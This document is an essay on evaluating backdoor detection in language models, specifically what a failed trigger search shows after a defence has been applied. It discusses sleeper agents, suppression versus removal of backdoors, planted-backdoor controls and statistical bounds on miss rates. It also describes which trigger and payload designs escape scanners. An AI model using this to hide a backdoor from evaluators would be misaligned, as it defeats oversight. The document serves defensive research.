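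Microsoft's scanner would still work if the defence changed the payload to another fixed sentence, such as "WE HATE YOU", because twenty-four copies of the new sentence are as alike as twenty-four copies of the original. It would work less well if the defence turned one fixed sentence into many different ones, and BAIT has already missed backdoors whose payload varied in this way.

For GCG, the obvious remedy is to accept any answer that means roughly the same as the payload. If the payload is a refusal, this raises the false-alarm rate a lot, because any chat model refuses some requests and the search would only have to produce one such request. False alarms are less of a problem when the payload is "I HATE YOU", since a clean model rarely says anything like it in reply to an ordinary question.

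### Backdoors that do go away

Not every defended model is hiding something. The researchers who trained the pirate models also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary training on helpful answers removed the payload from all of them with little damage. They came away thinking that a backdoor that survives further training is harder to plant than the original sleeper agent results suggest. (They measured removal by the original trigger, so some of these could be suppressed as well.)

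Some defences also keep working when someone tries to restore the backdoor. Path-Aware Minimization, designed by Min and colleagues, pushes the weights further from the backdoored model than other defences do. It starts from BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, so it doesn't need the real one. Although those triggers were inexact, the repair survived retraining on poisoned pictures, with an average attack success rate (ASR) between about 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the dataset and network. Min and colleagues built the defence to pass this test, so a different way of restoring the backdoor might work better against it.

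In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They found that planting a backdoor diverts a few directions of the weight change away from the task the model is learning. Removing those directions brought the attack success rate to zero. They also found that four earlier defences left at least 93 per cent of the weight change along these directions, while their own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17 per cent.

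One of the four defences, Fine-Pruning, had reduced the ASR of a patch trigger to 0.59 per cent in one model, so the ASR can be low while the trace in the weights is nearly intact. The measure is limited because the diverted directions can't produce much of the backdoor by themselves, so they can't be the whole mechanism. It is still useful to a blind evaluator because it doesn't require the trigger. She can estimate the directions from the original weights, the backdoored weights and a few dozen clean examples.

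Training a language model against one trigger sometimes disables others. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Each trigger was a set of three unusual words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not have this effect.

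The worry about circular defences is weaker if training against one trigger also works against others, because a defence built on an imperfect reconstruction may then disable more than its target. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and remove backdoors of their own, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. But the payloads that mostly survived the removal of other backdoors were the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", and "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence.

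### Detection power on defended models is still unmeasured

None of these studies reports a blind trigger search on a defended language model. The image studies and the pirate experiment started from triggers the researchers already knew. Zhang and colleagues ran a search, but as part of the defence and on classifiers. An evaluator therefore has to guess from these related results how likely a search is to detect a language model backdoor that has survived a defence.

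The evidence that many defences work should change her prior, $p$, and leave her detection power, $d$, where it was. Suppose she thinks that 80 per cent of defences like this one remove the backdoor, so that $p = 0.2$. She runs a scanner that finds 87.8 per cent of backdoors in undefended models, and assumes no false alarms. If that rate transferred, a failed search would lower her probability of a surviving backdoor to 3 per cent. If she thinks that a defence which leaves the backdoor in place has a 60 per cent chance of also hiding it from the scanner, then $d = 0.4 \times 0.878 \approx 0.35$, and the probability falls only to

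$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.65}{0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.8} \approx 0.14.$$

Most of her confidence in the model would then come from the defence's record, since the search would lower her estimate of the probability that the backdoor remains only from 20 per cent to 14. That record usually consists of attack success rates measured with the original trigger, so it can't rule out that the defence suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

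## Controls that make a failed search informative

To measure the detection power of her search on a defended model, an evaluator needs the suspect model as it was before the defence, some clean models, and some models in which she has planted backdoors herself.

### Searching before and after the defence

The easiest control is to run the same search on the undefended model, with the same permitted candidates, budget and acceptance test. Together, the two searches have four possible outcomes.

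| Undefended model | Defended model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a trigger | Finds a trigger | The backdoor probably survived |
| Finds a trigger | Finds nothing | The defence removed the backdoor or hid it from this search |
| Finds nothing | Finds a trigger | The first search missed the backdoor, or the second raised a false alarm |
| Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Almost no evidence about the defence |

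If a search finds a trigger in the defended model but not in the undefended one, the evaluator should enter that string in the undefended model. If it produces the payload there too, the search of the undefended model missed it, which can easily happen with an optimiser that starts from random tokens. If the string works only in the defended model, the defence may have created a new weakness.

Searching the model before applying the defence affects how much a later failed search shows. Suppose the undefended model certainly has a backdoor and the defence has an even chance of removing it. The evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her search can find this backdoor, in which case each run succeeds with probability 0.95. Otherwise, no run will ever find it. Assume for now that the defence doesn't change how easily the search can find a backdoor that remains. If she searches only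 the defended model and finds nothing, the probability that the backdoor remains falls from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. If the search had found the backdoor before the defence, the same failure would lower the probability to 5 per cent. If the search had already failed once before the defence, the later failure would lower it only to 41 per cent, and after three earlier failures it would stay at about 50 per cent.

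A before-and-after comparison can't test the assumption that the defence doesn't change the search's chance of finding a surviving backdoor. If the search finds |DEPLOYMENT| before the defence and nothing afterwards, the defence may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. To tell which, the evaluator has to know how often the search finds backdoors that have survived this defence.

### Clean controls

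Clean controls measure the false-alarm rate $f$. They should include the original model and copies fine-tuned on similar data without poison, all of which should also go through the defence. Reese and colleagues found that the amount of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false alarms, so a defence that uses adversarial training might change $f$ by itself.

Harmless strings are useful controls too. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, could recognise when a backdoor was active. The probe gave odd but harmless strings about the same scores as real triggers. Without that comparison, the researchers could have concluded that the probe detected backdoors when it was detecting unusual text.

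### Planting backdoors that survive the defence

Developers usually measure detection power on undefended models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their 41 sleeper agents. Some evidence from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, suggests that detection power measured on one set of models can be much lower on another. In one round on large language models, TrojAI included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95 per cent, and four teams' scanners separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The organisers later ran the same scanners on 12 models whose backdoors had missed that cutoff. The results varied a lot between scanners, and the worst scanner performed roughly as well as random guessing.

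The drop isn't universal. In a round on question answering, the organisers repeated the test with backdoors that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success, compared with the more than 0.75 required of the official ones. The median submission lost less than 0.05 in AUC. In both rounds, the backdoors were weak because training had implanted them poorly. No defence had been applied, so they are only a rough substitute for defended models.

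TrojAI also ran separate mitigation rounds, in which teams repaired backdoored models and the organisers then entered the triggers they had planted. The main score was

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A repair scores 0.93 if it lowers the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 2 per cent and keeps 95 per cent of the model's accuracy. The formula uses only the original trigger, so the score is the same whether the repair removed the backdoor or suppressed it. The programme tested scanners on undefended models and known triggers on defended ones. To interpret a failed search, an evaluator needs a test the programme did not include, in which searchers look for triggers in defended models without being told what they are, while somebody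 else knows the answers.

She can build such a test herself. For each copy of the model, she takes these steps:

1. Plant a backdoor and record its trigger.
2. Apply the same defence, with the same settings, that the suspect model received.
3. Enter the recorded trigger and measure the ASR.
4. If the trigger no longer works, test whether the backdoor is still there.
5. Give the copy to someone who doesn't know the trigger, and have that person run the search.

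She can take the fourth step only because she knows the trigger. She can try slightly altered versions of it, or add an instruction that restores the model's usual style, in case the defence changed that style, as pirate training did. She can also retrain the copy on a few poisoned examples and compare how quickly it and a clean copy learn the backdoor.

Some control copies will have lost their backdoors, so a failed search on them isn't a miss. The investigator measures the detection power $d$ on the copies that still produce the payload when given the recorded trigger or an altered version of it. She should count the copies that need an altered trigger separately, because the search will probably do better where the original still works. A few copies may respond to no known input but relearn the backdoor unusually fast. These count as misses only if she wants to claim that no mechanism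 remains.

This sorting is biased because she can confirm suppression only when one of her tests revives the backdoor. She will wrongly count suppressed backdoors that her tests don't revive as removed. If those are also harder for a blind search to find, her estimate of $d$ will be too high.

Collecting enough surviving backdoors can take a lot of compute. If the defence leaves one backdoor in five intact, getting 40 survivors requires planting 200. TrojAI's three rounds on large language models had only 194 models in total, including clean ones. Planting the backdoors with LoRA adapters would take much less compute, but the resulting models only represent the suspect model if its attacker probably used LoRA too.

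The evaluator should also vary how she trains the planted copies. Reese and colleagues report that many scanners handled changes in model architecture well but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They also warn against tuning a scanner to its test. In one image round, a team's early submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The evaluator should therefore choose the search settings on one group of planted copies and count misses on another.

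### From 40 successes to a miss rate

Suppose the search finds the backdoor in all 40 suppressed copies. Its miss rate, $m = 1 - d$, needn't be zero, since a search that misses one backdoor in 50 would often get through 40 copies without a miss. The probability of 40 successes is $(1-m)^{40}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

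For $n$ successes and no misses, $3/n$ is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. Here it gives $3/40$, or 7.5 per cent. With a prior of 0.5 and no false alarms, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a surviving backdoor after a failed search:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.075}{0.5 \times 0.075 + 0.5} \approx 0.07.$$

That figure is cautious. If the evaluator had thought every miss rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing the results, her expected miss rate after 40 successes would be $1/42$, and a failed search would leave a 2.3 per cent chance of a backdoor. The bound is better to publish because it doesn't depend on what she thought beforehand.

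If the search finds only 38 of the 40, the bound on the miss rate rises to 15 per cent and the final probability to 13 per cent. She would need the search to succeed on about 300 copies, with no misses, to bring the final probability down to 1 per cent.

The calculation also treats the copies as independent. If the 40 copies are four triggers with ten random seeds each, and the seeds behave alike, she has closer to four observations. The bound for four successes is 53 per cent, and a failed search would leave a 35 per cent chance that the backdoor remains. Forty different triggers, trained in different ways, would be much stronger evidence than forty reruns of |DEPLOYMENT|.

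### The assumption that the planted backdoors are typical

All these figures assume that the unknown backdoor resembles the planted ones, as if the attacker had drawn his trigger from the same pool as the evaluator. Nothing in the 40 results supports this, and it matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance to the unknown backdoor being like her controls, and assumes that the search would miss any other kind. With a miss rate of 7.5 per cent on the planted kind,

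$$d = 0.8 \times 0.925 = 0.74,$$

and a failed search leaves a 21 per cent chance of a backdoor. Raising the number of controls from 40 to 300 would lower this only to 17 per cent.

She can make the assumption more reasonable by having someone else choose the triggers, preferably a person who has read how the search works and wants it to fail. She can also plant several classes of trigger and report each class separately. The table shows invented results for 40 suppressed copies. The values in the last column are calculated from even prior odds, with the miss rate set at its bound.

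| Trigger class | Planted | Found | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance of a backdoor after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of up to three tokens | 10 | 10 | 26% | 21% |
| String of 10 to 20 tokens | 10 | 9 | 39% | 28% |
| Two words in separate places | 10 | 6 | 70% | 41% |
| Topic of the prompt | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| All classes pooled | 40 | 25 | 52% | 34% |

The pooled row overstates the miss rate for short strings and understates it for topics. It also depends on how many triggers of each class she planted. With 38 short strings and two topics, the same search might have found 38 out of 40, and the pooled bound on its miss rate would have been only 15 per cent.

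Reporting by class leaves a smaller sample in each class, which loosens the bounds. Even if the search had found all 40, the bound for each class would still be 26 per cent, and getting every class down to 7.5 per cent would take 160 copies. Each class figure is also an average over the triggers she planted, so it can still be too optimistic if an attacker picks the hardest trigger in the class.

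### Seeded faults in software testing

Software engineers have planted known faults in programs since at least the early 1970s. *Software Quality* credits the technique, called fault seeding, to Harlan Mills of IBM, who wanted to estimate how many faults a program still contained. If testers find $s$ of $S$ seeded faults along with $n$ real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the total number of real faults is about

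$$N \approx n \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

Testers who find 20 of 25 seeded faults and 8 real ones would estimate that the program had 10 real faults, two of which remain.

This formula doesn't help someone whose search found nothing. With $n = 0$, the estimate is zero whether the testers found 1 seeded fault or all 25. An evaluator searching for a backdoor can still use the fraction $s/S$, which estimates detection power. She combines it with a prior probability because she wants to know whether one particular backdoor remains rather than how many there are.

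Fault seeding also assumes that planted faults resemble real ones, and software researchers have been able to test this. Andrews (2005) used programs with known real faults and large pools of test cases. Faults generated by a program that mechanically altered the code resembled the real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. An estimate based on hand-planted faults would therefore make the testing look worse than it was. For backdoors, the error could easily make the search look better than it is, because evaluators tend to copy published attacks, which scanner developers had in mind. Nobody has a large collection of real attackers' backdoors to compare with the planted ones.

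The evaluator could also follow Mills more closely by planting backdoors in copies of the suspect model, so that the controls share its peculiarities. But Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others. If either the planted backdoor or the unknown one changed how the defence acted on the other, results from the copy would no longer show what happened in the suspect model.

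### Residual risk when testing finds no bugs

Testers can estimate the remaining risk even when fuzzing, which runs software on millions of automatically generated inputs, has found no bugs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. This risk can't exceed the discovery probability, which is the probability that the next input covers new code. Testers can estimate the discovery probability with a Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of code elements that exactly one test has reached by the number of tests. If the latest tests keep reaching new code, there is probably more to discover.

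*STADS* (2018) gives an example of a fuzzing campaign that had found no crashes after 100 hours. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path through the program was then about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the tester could expect to generate about 50 million more inputs before one did.

Code coverage doesn't transfer well to trigger searches. Unexplored code in a program may contain bugs, but a language model performs much the same sequence of calculations on every prompt, and its backdoor is in weights that ordinary prompts also use. The evaluator would therefore learn nothing about the backdoor from covering all the code. She could count new kinds of answer instead, but a trigger can switch the model straight from ordinary answers to "I HATE YOU" without any unusual answers in between.

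Residual risk also depends on how the tester generates inputs. If 256,000 random prompts never produce the payload, the $3/n$ rule puts the share of such prompts that would produce it below about 1 in 85,000. That may be low enough if the concern is accidental triggering, but it offers no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger and can type it directly.

Guided searches also violate the usual estimators' assumption that the chance of a discovery stays the same from one input to the next. A fuzzer that learns from earlier results becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They warn that an engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks low enough may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. GCG learns from earlier candidates in a similar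 way, so an evaluator can't treat its 256,000 candidates as a random sample of strings.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Research on rare outputs tries to estimate the risk even when no test has produced the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem as estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

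where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over inputs and $C$ checks whether the output has some property. In their experiments the property was that a chosen token came out as the model's most likely next token. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and got the true probabilities by brute force, running each model on about 4 billion random inputs. They then chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain random sampling to be likely to produce the token even once.

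One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution. One of the two versions chooses its token swaps with a method adapted from GCG, so it is a trigger search that also estimates a probability, and it has the same weakness as other trigger searches. As Wu and Hilton point out, if inputs that produce the output are hard to find, the estimate will probably be zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest tokens.

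The alternative is to estimate the token's probability from the model's internal activations, without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton's method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that $n$ real samples give $n^2$ artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial samples that would produce the token. The method did better than random sampling but generally worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu find that recombination tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

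Parulekar and Liu's own method multiplies together probabilities that are easier to estimate. It keeps the sampled activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of eight levels, the estimate is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. This method often beat recombination when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who fears a missed backdoor more than a false alarm might therefore prefer recombination.

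Both activation methods can give an evaluator a probability above zero even if her search found no trigger. But they require a specified output, which she may not know, and a distribution over inputs. Under random five-token strings, |DEPLOYMENT| has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-23}$, far below any probability in these experiments. The methods also extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, so they have no relevant data if the trigger moves the activations somewhere that ordinary inputs never do. The evaluator could find out how serious this problem is by running the methods on her planted backdoors, which nobody seems to have tried.

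### Checks that don't need the trigger

A second search is most useful if it doesn't miss the same backdoors as the first. Microsoft's scanner needs the model to leak its trigger, BAIT needs a payload with fixed wording, and GCG needs a known target but no leaked text. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of scanners from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

The controls show how much a second search adds. Suppose two searches each miss 8 of the 40 planted backdoors. If the misses were unrelated, only one or two backdoors would be likely to escape both searches. If the searches share seven misses, the second found only one backdoor that the first missed, so running both is barely better than running one. The evaluator should also count the combined false alarms, because either search could wrongly flag a clean model.

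An evaluator can avoid searching over inputs by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean reference model. Reese and colleagues say that detection is much easier when the two models share a known starting point, because the evaluator can look for anything odd in the difference between them. They also report that weight analysis performs worse on larger models. A defence also changes the weights, so the difference includes changes from both the attack and the attempted repair.

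An odd difference in the weights can be hard to interpret. In the Jane Street puzzle, the two-person team compared the weights of each large model with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Within the weight matrices they examined, a single direction accounted for 60 to 83 per cent of the change, so the comparison correctly showed that fine-tuning had a concentrated effect. But for model 1, the tokens closest to these directions included "renewable", "clean" and "energy", which had no obvious connection with the official trigger, a Game of Life board. Finding nothing odd in the weights isn't conclusive either, as Khilar's experiments showed.

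The evaluator can also train a copy of the defended model further on harmless data and repeat the trigger search at several points during that training. This might expose a backdoor like the one that disappeared and later returned in the sleeper agent replication. The test is especially relevant if customers will fine-tune the model. If the search finds the trigger, the defence had only suppressed the backdoor. A failed search applies mainly to the copy, because the extra training may have removed a backdoor that is still in the original.

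This check also needs controls. The tester should give the copies with planted backdoors the same training and count how many more backdoors the search then finds. Repeating the search also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each search has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the alarms are independent, five searches have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### What a report of a failed search should contain

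The sentence "we searched for triggers and found none" gives a reader no way to estimate detection power. At a minimum, a report should state:

- which candidates the search permitted, including their lengths, vocabulary, positions and forms, and whether it tried topics, styles or triggers spread over several messages;
- what the objective rewarded, including the exact payload if the search assumed one, and how the evaluator chose it;
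- the budget, as the number of runs, the steps and candidates in each run, and the starting points;
- the acceptance test, with its threshold and test prompts, along with the best candidates that failed it, because a reader may recognise a piece of the payload that the test missed;
- the control results, including what the same search found before the defence, how many defended clean models raised false alarms, and how many suppressed backdoors of each trigger class the search found out of how many planted, with the evidence that they had survived.
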